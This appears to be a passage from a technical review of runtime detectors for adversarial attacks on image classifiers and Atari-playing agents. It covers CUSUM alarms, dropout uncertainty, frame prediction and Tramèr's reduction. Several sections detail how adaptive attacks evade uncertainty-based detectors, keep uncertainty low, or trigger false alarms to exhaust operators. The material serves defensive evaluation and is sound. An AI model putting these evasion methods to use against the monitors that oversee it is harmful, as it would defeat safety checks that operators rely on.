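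Mittag and colleagues measured how much averaging delays detection. For faults of medium severity, increasing the window from 1 step to 20 raised their detector's AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 and its mean delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. At 15 decisions a second, the extra delay is about a quarter of a second. That delay is worth accepting for a fault that persists, but averaging may be a bad choice for the sparse attacks that Kos and Song described. A single attacked frame that scored five standard deviations above the clean mean would be obvious on its own, but in an average of 20 independent frames it would stand out by only 1.1 standard deviations of that average.

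A cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, does not need a fixed window. It adds up how far each score exceeds the clean mean $\bar u$, after subtracting a small allowance $k$, and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+u(x_t)-\bar u-k\big).$$

The alarm sounds when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$. With a clean mean of 0.02, an allowance of 0.01 and a limit of 0.10, attacked frames that score 0.05 add 0.02 each, so the alarm sounds on the fifth. One isolated frame with a score of 0.09 adds 0.06, and the following clean frames bring $S_t$ back down. An attack that keeps the score at 0.03 or less adds nothing and can continue indefinitely without setting off the alarm.

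A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) cites a proof that, as the permitted false alarm rate $\alpha$ becomes small, this kind of test has the shortest possible worst-case expected delay. The limit is $|\ln\alpha|$, so cutting the rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the limit. The proof is for a version that sums log-likelihood ratios, which requires knowing the score distribution before and after the change. A defender can estimate the distribution for clean frames but not reliably for attacked ones, so the result does not apply directly.

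Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, used a cumulative sum to detect disturbances that persist over time, such as a smudge on a camera lens. In CartPole, they added noise to the observations and then changed only how the noise at one step related to earlier steps, keeping its size the same. Their detector, which computes statistics over the last ten observations, raised an alarm after 13 to 23 steps on average. A detector based on one-step prediction error used the same cumulative-sum rule but took 79 to 199 steps, because its score distinguished disturbed steps from normal ones poorly (single-step AUC of 0.51 to 0.62).

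They also defined the false alarm rate per episode. They recorded the highest cumulative sum in each clean episode and set the limit so that only 1% of those episodes would exceed it. This is much stricter than flagging 1% of frames. An episode of Pong lasts about 1,250 frames, so a 1% rate per frame would produce 12 or 13 false alarms in an average game. Because their version has no allowance $k$, the sum tends to rise during a long clean episode, and a limit set on short episodes may be too low for longer ones.

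The same idea can give a formal guarantee. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a threshold based on the highest score in each successful run, using conformal prediction, a method that turns past scores into a limit with a known error rate. With $M$ clean episodes, the designer sorts their highest scores and sets the threshold to the one in position $\lceil(M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$. The chance of any false alarm in a new clean episode is then at most $\delta$. Correlation between frames does not invalidate this guarantee, because the calculation treats each episode as one observation. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 clean episodes. *SAFE* (2025) describes a variant whose threshold changes during a run. Both guarantees assume that new episodes come from the same conditions as the calibration episodes, and neither limits the rate of missed attacks.

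### Thresholds that go out of date

Clean scores usually change when the environment changes. Suppose they follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows a 1% false positive rate. If new lighting or a different camera raises the mean by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 3.4%, or about 30 false alarms a minute at 15 decisions a second. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the rate becomes 9.2%, or about 83 false alarms a minute. These alarms correctly flag less familiar frames, but they do not indicate an attack.

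Retraining the agent has a similar effect, because new weights change the score of every frame and a new policy leads the agent to different frames. An engineer therefore has to recalibrate the threshold after each update, just as UBOOD recalculates its threshold during training. Recalibrating automatically on recent frames would save work, but it could let an attacker raise the threshold with a series of mild perturbations. Recalibrating on a stored set of trusted clean episodes avoids this as long as the environment stays the same.

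Clean scores can also drift within an episode. Mittag and colleagues standardised each score using the clean mean and standard deviation for that time step, which cut the average detection delay by about 16 steps compared with using one mean and standard deviation for the whole episode. This method suits tasks that always unfold in the same order, but it fits Pong less well because the ball may be anywhere at a given step. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports shorter delays, at the same or lower false alarm rates, from a cumulative-sum test whose limit depends on the driving system's current operating mode. A Pong detector could have one threshold for rallies and another for the moments after a point, provided that an attack could not also mislead the software that identifies the mode.

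### What to do after an alarm

Stopping is the simplest response to an alarm. It suits a robot arm that can hold its position, but many systems cannot stop safely. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives the example of a drone that responds by landing and may come down in trees or on a road. The designer therefore has to check that the response is safe from the state in which the alarm occurs.

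A safe default action keeps the system running, and one driving study described below uses a failsafe action. In a game the default might be "noop", but Huang and colleagues' attack in Pong caused the agent to choose that same action. Responding to the alarm with "noop" would therefore have lost the point even though the detector had correctly flagged the frame.

UBOOD's proposed response is to hand control to a human supervisor. A person cannot take over within a fifteenth of a second, so handover works only if the system can wait or hold a safe state until they do. Handover also requires few false alarms. Mittag and colleagues warn that false positives can train operators to disregard alerts, and at nine a minute operators would soon learn to do so.

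Switching to a second policy is faster. Danesh and Fern describe earlier work by Rotman and colleagues, in which an agent switches from its learned policy to a safe heuristic when its uncertainty is too high. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a system that instead calculates which states it could soon reach and switches to a safety controller if any of them is dangerous. This avoids reacting to frames that are strange but harmless. But if the second policy or the safety calculation relies on the same camera, the attack may mislead it too, so a separate sensor would give better protection.

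The system also needs a rule for returning control to the agent. If the fallback policy leads to states that the agent rarely visited in training, the alarm could keep sounding after the attack ends, and the agent would never regain control. Replacing a suspect frame with a reconstructed or predicted one avoids switching policies, provided the replacement is accurate.

A second check that removed harmless alarms would reduce some of these problems. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes one for robots, in which a model that processes images and text discards anomalies that do not threaten the task. This could work well for a changed background. It is riskier against adversarial perturbations, because if an image looks normal to a person, the filter may also classify it as normal and discard a genuine alarm.

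The lower the detector's precision, the milder the response to an alarm should be. Suppose an alarm is genuine with probability $P$, and the response prevents a loss $L$ if the alarm is genuine but does harm $C$ if it is false. The response is worthwhile only if $PL>(1-P)C$. At a precision of 8%, $L$ must be more than 11.5 times $C$. Slowing a vehicle might meet this condition where an emergency stop on a motorway would not.

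The calculation changes if attackers provoke false alarms on purpose. Everett and colleagues note that reversing the sign of the gradient step they used to lower mutual information raises it instead. They tested only lowering it, on unfamiliar images, so their results do not measure how easily an attacker could trigger an alarm on a familiar image. Triggering an alarm should be easier than evading the detector, though, because the attacker doesn't have to change the agent's action while keeping the score low. An attacker who can do this can stop the robot at will if every alarm stops it. If every alarm calls a person instead, the attacker can send false alarms until the operator ignores them, then begin the real attack.

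## Tests on image classifiers, including attackers who know of the check

Researchers have tested disagreement-based detectors mostly on image classifiers. Classifiers and agents use the same kinds of convolutional network, and the same scores and gradient attacks can be applied to both, so these tests can show whether small perturbations raise the score at all.

If a detector fails on classifiers, there is little reason to expect it to work on agents, which are mostly a harder setting. Success on classifiers is weaker evidence. A classifier has a fixed training set with correct labels, which suits Bayesian inference better than an agent's shifting data, and its test images usually resemble its training images. An agent's detector also has to tolerate genuine states that are rare in training and near-ties between actions. The main exception is that attackers face fewer constraints on classifiers.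 They can take as long as they like on each image, and the usual limits on perturbation size are larger than those in many Atari tests.

### Dropout and density

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues proposed one of the first detectors to use dropout uncertainty. They trained convolutional classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), with dropout at a rate of 0.5 near the output. The detector ran each image through the network 50 times with dropout on, computed the variance of each class's probability, and averaged the variances over the classes.

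They also used a second score, a density estimate, which measures how close an image's features in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the predicted label. A logistic regression combined the two scores, and its AUC was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.90 on SVHN and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. The combination did better than either score alone, but the regression had trained on images altered by the same attacks it later had to detect.

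The table shows how often each attack raised an image's dropout uncertainty above that of the original. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of the basic iterative method, an early form of PGD. One stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps. JSMA changes a few pixels by large amounts.

| Attack | MNIST: uncertainty rose (%) | CIFAR-10: uncertainty rose (%) | CIFAR-10: AUC of combined detector |
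|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2 | 74.7 | 0.72 |
| Basic iterative, stopping early | 99.2 | 83.4 | 0.81 |
| Basic iterative, continuing | 60.7 | 4.0 | 0.95 |
| JSMA | 98.7 | 93.5 | 0.92 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5 | 92.9 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack that continued after the label changed raised uncertainty for only 4% of images. This is probably because sampled networks disagree most near the boundary between two labels, and an attack that moves well past the boundary reaches a region where they agree on the wrong label. The combined detector still did well because the density estimate fell for nearly all the attacked images. With dropout alone, a detector that flags high uncertainty would have ranked most of them as safer than the originals.

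### Evading the dropout detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, soon tested ten detection methods, including both of Feinman and colleagues' scores, each on its own. They rebuilt the dropout detector with 30 passes per image. On MNIST it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images with a false positive rate below 1%. When an attacker used Carlini and Wagner's own, stronger attack without adapting it to the detector, the detector caught 75% of the altered images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

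They then tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights and the detector. The first attack combined the classifier and the uncertainty score in one objective, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The attack failed because the score was on a very different scale from the rest of the objective, so the search could not balance the two. The second attack looked for images that many sampled networks would misclassify in the same way, since the score is low when the networks agree. It evaded the detector 98% of the time.

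Evading the check required larger changes to the images. Carlini and Wagner measured distortion as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. On MNIST, mean distortion rose from 2.05 for an unprotected network to 3.68 with the check, which people may start to notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the images still looked unaltered. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 1.1 changes each number by about five of the 256 brightness levels.

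An attacker without the defender's weights did almost as well. Carlini and Wagner trained a second network on different data, computed perturbations for it and tested them on the first network. On MNIST, 90% of the perturbations still worked, and allowing 15% more distortion raised this to 98%. Carlini and Wagner explain that dropout forces an attacker to find a perturbation that works on many networks, which is about as hard as finding one that transfers to an unseen network.

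They considered dropout the only one of the ten methods that they had not completely broken. An attacker needs a larger perturbation to evade it, which could help protect an agent if something else limits the perturbation's size. For example, a limit of $\varepsilon=0.01$ would rule out the average change of 0.02 that evasion took on CIFAR-10. But Atari agents can fail at much smaller perturbations, so evading their detectors may also take smaller ones.

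The density score would not have eliminated the gap, because CIFAR-10 images altered by the static attack had a higher density than their originals 80% of the time.

### Further tests on digits

Two other early papers reported that Bayesian networks were uncertain about attacked digits. Rawat and colleagues compared four approximations to the posterior: MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop, probabilistic backpropagation and variational matrix Gaussian. Predictive entropy, variation ratio and mutual information all rose as FGSM perturbations grew. They also rose when the perturbations came from a separate, ordinary network.

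Rawat and colleagues plotted these increases but gave no AUC or detection rate, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Probabilistic backpropagation reacted sharply even to perturbations too small to see, but it gave highly confident predictions for some images of pure noise, which weakens the link between uncertainty and unfamiliarity.

In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal (2017) tried to improve the approximation itself by replacing the usual KL divergence with alpha-divergences, a family that includes that KL divergence at $\alpha=0$. Higher values of $\alpha$ penalise the approximation more for leaving out plausible weights. Li and Gal trained fully connected networks on MNIST with $\alpha$ at 0, 0.5 and 1, and attacked them with FGSM at step sizes up to 0.5. The dropout networks, especially the one with $\alpha=1$, lost less accuracy than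 an ordinary network. Their predictive entropy rose with the step size, while the ordinary network still assigned high probability to its wrong answers.

A second attack altered images of other digits in up to 40 small steps to make the networks classify them as 0. The ordinary network confidently classified a 7 as a 0 while the image still looked like a 7. The dropout networks remained fairly uncertain, and by the time they became confident, the image looked like a 0. This is close to the best result for a defender, because the attacker had to change what a person would see.

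Li and Gal called these results initial and gave no detection rate. Their score was predictive entropy, which includes aleatoric uncertainty. The same measure did very badly in the next test on photographs.

### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal used larger images and a much larger network. They took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained on a large photograph collection, and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer that distinguished cats from dogs. The convolutional layers stayed deterministic, and they made 20 passes per image. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean images and images with random noise. The table gives the AUC of two scores from the dropout network, with the size limit in brightness levels out of 255.

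| Attack | Limit | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 5 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 90% |
| Fast gradient | 5 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 56% |
| Momentum iterative | 5 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 92% |
| Basic iterative | 10 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Fast gradient | 10 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 55% |
| Momentum iterative | 10 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 91% |

Mutual information was the only useful score, and even its best AUC, 0.73, is low for an alarm. If scores on attacked and unattacked images followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with that AUC would catch about 7% of attacked images while flagging 1% of unattacked ones. Against the fast gradient attack, the AUC fell to 0.50 or slightly below once Smith and Gal removed the images whose label the attack had not changed.

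Predictive entropy did far worse than chance against the iterative attacks because the network was unusually confident about the altered images. An alarm for unusually low entropy would have had an AUC of about 0.95 against the momentum attack. But this defence would be fragile, since an attacker could stop closer to the decision boundary, where entropy is higher. A defender would also have to know in advance whether attacks would raise or lower entropy.

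Smith and Gal did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence. They blamed its shortcomings on its crude approximation of the posterior and expected better inference to help.

Feng and colleagues later examined the published code and found three errors that affect these figures:

- **Normalisation.** The code left the batch-normalisation layers in training mode, so they rescaled each image using statistics from the other images in its batch. It also processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches. The score could therefore differ between groups because of the batch, whatever the individual image contained.
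- **Noisy images.** The code cut the pixel values of the noisy images to between 0 and 1 although the originals ran up to 255. This destroyed most of the information in them and made them look alike. The network had little epistemic uncertainty about them, so they were easy to tell from attacked images.
- **A repeated softmax.** The Bayesian network had already applied a softmax to its outputs, and the attack software applied another. With two classes, a probability of 99% then becomes 73%. This flattens the loss and weakens the attack.

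After Feng and colleagues corrected the code, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. When the threshold removed the most uncertain images, accuracy on the rest stayed flat or fell, whereas a working detector would have raised it. The AUCs in the table are therefore not reliable evidence that mutual information detects attacks.

### Attacks designed to keep uncertainty low

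In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) found that even simple, untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. Their models included Gaussian processes, which are designed so that their uncertainty can rise on inputs far from the training data. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) then looked for perturbations that would defeat such thresholds in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*.

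The attack searched for images that a Gaussian process would misclassify with more than 95% confidence, and with no more uncertainty than it had about the original. It succeeded on every image, except in cases where confidence fell just short, at about 94.8%. Keeping uncertainty low required hardly any extra distortion. On the task of telling 3s from 8s, the average change per pixel was 0.029 when the attack targeted only confidence and 0.030 when it also kept uncertainty low.

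The same images fooled Bayesian neural networks, although the attack had not used those networks. The networks were normally more uncertain when they were wrong, and this still held for images from a standard Carlini-Wagner attack on an ordinary network. The pattern reversed on the specially designed images, and the networks gave many wrong answers with high confidence and low uncertainty. An attacker might therefore evade a Bayesian detector by designing images against a different kind of Bayesian model.

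All these tasks had only two classes, and the attackers' Gaussian processes trained on just 750 examples. In one clothing task, the perturbations were also large. The results show that uncertainty can stay low under attack, but they don't give a detection rate for a realistic network.

### Feng and colleagues' tests

Feng and colleagues also ran new tests on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They compared three inference methods mentioned earlier, MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with function-space variational inference, which focuses on fitting a distribution over the network's outputs rather than its weights. They used a small convolutional network for the first two data sets and an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. Their dropout networks applied dropout after every activation function, so the convolutional layers were random too, unlike those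 in the cats-and-dogs test.

The perturbation limits were 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10. FGSM and PGD aimed only to change the label. A third attack, PGD+, first changed the label and then lowered uncertainty within the same limit. PGD used 40 steps and PGD+ used 80, with ten sampled networks at each step.

Feng and colleagues scored detectors on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. They removed the most uncertain images first and measured the classifier's accuracy on the rest. The score, called average selective accuracy, is the mean of these accuracies as the share removed goes from 0 to 99%. If the classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5 by their calculation. Random removal scores 50, and removing all the clean images first scores 12.5.

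The best and worst values are calculated as if accuracy changed in a straight line, which is not quite right. After a perfect detector removes a quarter of the images, 50 of every 75 left are clean, so accuracy is 67% rather than the 75% a straight line would give. The correct limits are about 84.7 and 15.3.

| Data set | Inference method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
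| MNIST | MC dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | Function-space inference | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST | MC dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space inference | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
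| CIFAR-10 | Bayes by Backprop | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space inference | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

The FGSM scores overstate how well the detectors worked. On CIFAR-10, the dropout network still classified 26% of FGSM images correctly, so accuracy on the mixture was already about 60% before the detector removed anything. The score of 77.0 is therefore an improvement on 60 rather than 50. Some MNIST scores exceed the supposed maximum for the same reason.

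Under PGD, the dropout detector's score on CIFAR-10 fell to 22.9, far below chance, so it mostly rejected clean images and kept attacked ones. The attack was designed only to reduce accuracy, so even an attacker unaware of the detector would have defeated it. Targeting uncertainty as well lowered the score only to 19.7, because it was already so low.

Feinman and colleagues' results had already shown signs of this weakness. PGD runs all its steps even if the label changes early, and each step pushes the averaged prediction further towards the wrong answer, so predictive entropy falls. FGSM takes a single step and often ends where the networks' predictions are still uncertain.

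Feng and colleagues also tested attacks on images from a different data set, such as house numbers shown to the CIFAR-10 classifier. Dropout uncertainty separated the house numbers from CIFAR-10 images well, with an average selective accuracy of 77.5. When they used PGD to alter the house numbers and lower the uncertainty, the score fell to 15.3, the worst possible value. An out-of-distribution detector can therefore fail completely if an attacker chooses and perturbs the unfamiliar input.

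### How far the failure extends

Except in the cats-and-dogs comparison, Feng and colleagues used total uncertainty, since they had found no advantage in the epistemic part. Mutual information can rank images differently, so the table does not directly measure how well an agent's detector would work if it used mutual information. The table still gives little reason for optimism about such a detector, because PGD made the networks very confident about the wrong answers, and when entropy is low, mutual information must be low too.

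The table also covers only one perturbation limit per data set. Compared with the $\varepsilon=0.01$ common in Atari tests, the limit is about three times as large for CIFAR-10 and 30 times as large for MNIST. At smaller limits, Feng and colleagues measured only accuracy, and found no clear advantage for Bayesian networks over ordinary ones. They left the effect of perturbation size on detection for future work.

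Time also limits the attacker. These attacks used at least 40 steps, and only about 12 steps would fit into one frame of Pong on Tekgul and Marchal's hardware, even if the ten sampled networks ran in parallel. An attacker could close this small gap with faster hardware or fewer steps.

Feng and colleagues also found errors in earlier work beyond the cats-and-dogs test. Bortolussi and colleagues' code had the numerical overflow described earlier, repeated the softmax, and averaged the gradients of separate networks instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction. After corrections, the accuracy under PGD of a network trained on MNIST with Bayes by Backprop fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. Jiaru Zhang and colleagues had proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust, but their code computed each attack against a single randomly chosen network. Correcting the attack lowered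 accuracy from 3.6% to 0.04% at a limit of 0.3.

BATER, which Li and colleagues described in 2021, adds random noise to a network's weights and examines how the outputs of its hidden layers vary. Deng and colleagues designed a Bayesian module that attaches to an existing network. Feng and colleagues did not test either method because neither uses standard Bayesian inference for the whole network. A score from hidden layers may have an advantage, because a confident output does not automatically make it low, but an adaptive attacker could target those layers too.

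Another option is to train Bayesian networks on attacked images, but this can make detection harder. Doan and colleagues observed that doing so directly may make the posterior collapse onto one solution. The sampled networks would then be nearly identical, so the detector would have almost no disagreement to measure.

### Whether better inference would help

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did much better than the other methods on MNIST. Its score stayed at 60.2 under PGD+, while the next best, dropout, scored 27.3. The Monte Carlo network still misclassified almost every image altered by PGD, but it was often more uncertain about them than about clean ones. These results are consistent with Smith and Gal's view that dropout misses uncertainty that a better approximation would capture, and with Gal and Smith's theorem about ideal networks.

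A score of 60 is still less than a third of the way from chance to perfect. The same method scored 41.3 on FashionMNIST, which is worse than removing images at random. Its failure when the pictures change from digits to clothing suggests that accurate inference is not enough.

The attack may also have been relatively weak against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It used ten sampled networks per step for every method, and ten samples represent a varied posterior less well than a narrow one. Feng and colleagues did not need more samples to break the classifiers, and they said they aimed to show vulnerability, not to make the attacks as strong as possible. A stronger attack might lower the MNIST score further.

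Alternatives to dropout that need less computation than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave no consistent benefit. The more sophisticated function-space inference scored 20.1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.7 for dropout, and did worse than dropout on the other two data sets under PGD+. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was practical only for a network of about 100,000 parameters. The usual Atari network has 17 times as many, so most agents cannot use the method to get even the partial success seen on MNIST.

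### Testing against an adaptive attacker

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because the attack may have been badly designed. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported that the dropout detector caught 60% of adaptive attacks. Their successful attack used the same knowledge of the detector and differed only in what it optimised.

Carlini and Wagner recommend testing with strong iterative attacks, including one that tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. They also ask for results on more than MNIST, because several defences that slowed attacks on its handwritten digits did nothing on photographs. For Bayesian networks, Feng and colleagues also recommend attacking the averaged prediction, with the normalisation layers fixed and the random parts of the network switched on. Testers should also check for zero gradients,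 which can make a weak detector look strong.

Increasing the perturbation limit is another way to test the attack. With a large enough limit, an attacker could replace one image with a genuine image of another class, which no detector should flag. If the attack still fails at very large limits, it is probably faulty.

Results should include the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less, as Carlini and Wagner ask. Feng and colleagues' average selective accuracy doesn't provide this figure, but their scores are low enough that the conclusion is still clear. A higher average, such as 60 or 70, would not show whether a detector could work at a usable false alarm rate.

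A complete test would also cover attempts to cause false alarms. Feng and colleagues describe an attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that raises uncertainty on correctly classified images and lowers it on misclassified ones. The attack worked on ordinary and dropout networks, but it needs the correct label for each image, which an attacker may not have. An attacker targeting an agent might be able to use the agent's preferred action in place of the label.

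### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting attacked images is closely linked to classifying them correctly, although detection seems easier because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

Suppose a classifier with a detector either gives an image a label or rejects it. It is robust for a clean image $x$ with label $y$, up to distance $\varepsilon$, if it labels $x$ correctly and gives every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ either the label $y$ or a rejection. From any such system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$:

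1. Given an image $\hat x$, run the original system. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to produce $\hat x$. The search in step 2 will find at least one accepted image, because $x$ itself is within range. Any accepted image $x'$ that it finds satisfies

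$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon .$$

The original system is robust up to $\varepsilon$, so it must have given $x'$ the correct label. The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

The search in step 2 is far too slow to run on a real network, so the construction doesn't produce a practical classifier, but it can be used to check whether a claim about detection is plausible. Suppose a paper reports 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. The construction would then give a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best classifier known in 2021, without extra training data, achieved about 79%. The detection claim is therefore as surprising as a claim to beat that record by 11 points.

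Tramèr argues that robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computation, and the construction needs no additional data. This matters because the comparison would prove little if unlimited computation made robust classification much easier, as it could. He applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known, which none of the papers had mentioned. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

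The proof also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ gives a slow detector that is robust up to $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of another image that the classifier labels differently. Detection can therefore double the size of the perturbations a system withstands, but the theorem makes a larger gain unlikely.

The argument also applies when $y$ is the action an agent should take on a clean frame rather than a class label. If a Pong detector caught every perturbation up to $\varepsilon=0.04$ that changed the agent's action, with almost no false alarms, that would imply a policy whose actions stayed the same under any perturbation up to 0.02. At that size, the robustly trained agent that Tekgul and Marchal attacked did hardly better than an undefended one. A similar claim for $\varepsilon=0.02$ would be easier to believe,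 since the robustly trained agent kept a perfect score at 0.01, although an agent can win every point even if perturbations change some of its actions.

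## Tests on reinforcement learning agents

Only one published experiment appears to have measured how well an image-based agent's Bayesian uncertainty detects attacks. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) ran it on Atari games in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, using dropout only as a baseline for a different detector. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated it, with dropout or with a better approximation to the posterior.

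### Dropout as a detector on five Atari games

Lin and colleagues trained DQN agents on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man, using the usual Atari network and three random initialisations per game. They kept only agents that earned at least 80% of the maximum reward at the end of training. For the dropout detector, they trained a DQN with a dropout rate of 0.2 before the fully connected layers, left dropout on during play, and ran each frame through the network 30 times. Using more than 20 passes made little difference.

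This was the design that needs less computation, with randomness only after the convolutional layers. Lin and colleagues took the idea from Feinman and colleagues' classifier tests, but they don't say which formula they used to turn the 30 outputs into a score. This omission is significant because an attack can lower predictive entropy while raising mutual information.

The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method and Carlini-Wagner, all with a limit of $\varepsilon=0.003$. This limit is about three quarters of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so the test covers only very small perturbations. The attacker altered the frame at each time step with probability one half. Lin and colleagues ran the agent five times per game.

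Lin and colleagues counted an attacked frame as a positive only if the attack changed the agent's action. They argued that including failed attacks could make a detector look unreasonably good. This rule focuses the evaluation on frames where the agent went wrong, but it makes precision harder to interpret. Suppose an episode has 1,000 frames, the attacker alters 500, and 300 of the attacks change the action. If the other 200 attacked frames count as negatives, a detector that flags frames at random has a precision of 30%. If they are left out, its precision is 37.5%. Counting them as negatives also lowers a detector's precision whenever it correctly flags a perturbation that didn't change the action.

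Lin and colleagues' frame-prediction detector compared favourably with dropout in all five games and against all three attacks. It also compared favourably with an autoencoder and with feature squeezing, which smooths the image with a filter and checks whether the output changes. Lin and colleagues present these results as precision-recall curves and state no detection rates, so the experiment ranks the detectors but does not establish whether dropout was good enough to use.

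Half the frames in this test were under attack, so a detector could have a good curve and still have a high false alarm rate. Suppose every attack succeeds and a detector reaches 90% recall at 95% precision. Its false positive rate is then 4.7%, which would cause about 43 false alarms a minute in ordinary play at 15 decisions a second.

The comparison may also understate what Bayesian uncertainty can do. Lin and colleagues report only one dropout rate and one placement of the dropout layers, and they tested no other approximation to the posterior. On the other hand, their attacker did not adapt to the detector. Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack evaded a similar dropout detector on classifiers 98% of the time, and nobody appears to have tried an equivalent attack on an agent that uses dropout.

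### Frame prediction and action replacement

The detector that did better uses something a classifier lacks, which is a record of what has just happened. A separate network predicts the current frame $\hat x_t$ from the previous $m$ frames and the actions the agent took. The agent's policy then processes both the predicted frame and the observed one, and the detector adds up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities:

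$$D_t=\sum_a\big|\pi(a|\hat x_t)-\pi(a|x_t)\big| .$$

The system raises an alarm if $D_t$ exceeds a threshold. If a policy with two actions gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) on the predicted frame and (0.1, 0.9) on the observed one, the distance $D_t$ is 1.6 out of a possible 2.

Comparing the policy's action on the current image with its action on a predicted frame can reveal an attack that dropout would miss because every sampled network selects the same wrong action. The prediction does not depend on the current image, so the policy can still select a different action on the predicted frame.

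To train the predictor, Lin and colleagues recorded a million frames per game from agents that took a random action 30% of the time. The network encodes the past frames, combines the encoding with the chosen action, and decodes the result into an image. They first trained it to predict one step ahead, then three, then five.

The method depends on accurate predictions. Lin and colleagues tested versions of the Pong predictor saved at six stages between 40,000 and 640,000 training iterations, and the more accurate versions detected attacks better. They expect the method to suit games and controlled robotics, but not open settings where appearance varies widely and the near future is uncertain.

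Frame prediction also lets the agent respond to an alarm by choosing its action from the predicted frame instead of the flagged one. Lin and colleagues varied the share of attacked frames from none to all and averaged the reward over five trials per game. Agents that used predicted frames kept performing well even when the attacker altered a large share of frames, whereas choosing a random action after each alarm did not preserve the reward. A dropout score does not provide a substitute frame, so a system that uses it needs another way to respond to alarms.

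The predictor's inputs are earlier frames, which may also be perturbed during a long attack. Lin and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the attacker computed those perturbations for the policy, not the predictor. In three games, $D_t$ still distinguished attacked periods from clean ones when the attack continued for 200 frames, or about 13 seconds.

That argument no longer applies if the attacker knows about the predictor. Lin and colleagues discussed two adaptive strategies. An attacker could start $m$ steps early to mislead the predictor, but would then have to alter more frames and be easier to notice. An attacker could also search for past frames that make the predictor output an adversarial example for the policy. Lin and colleagues knew of no predictor that could produce one. They did not test either strategy and called adaptive attackers an open problem.

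### Smaller projects and recent work

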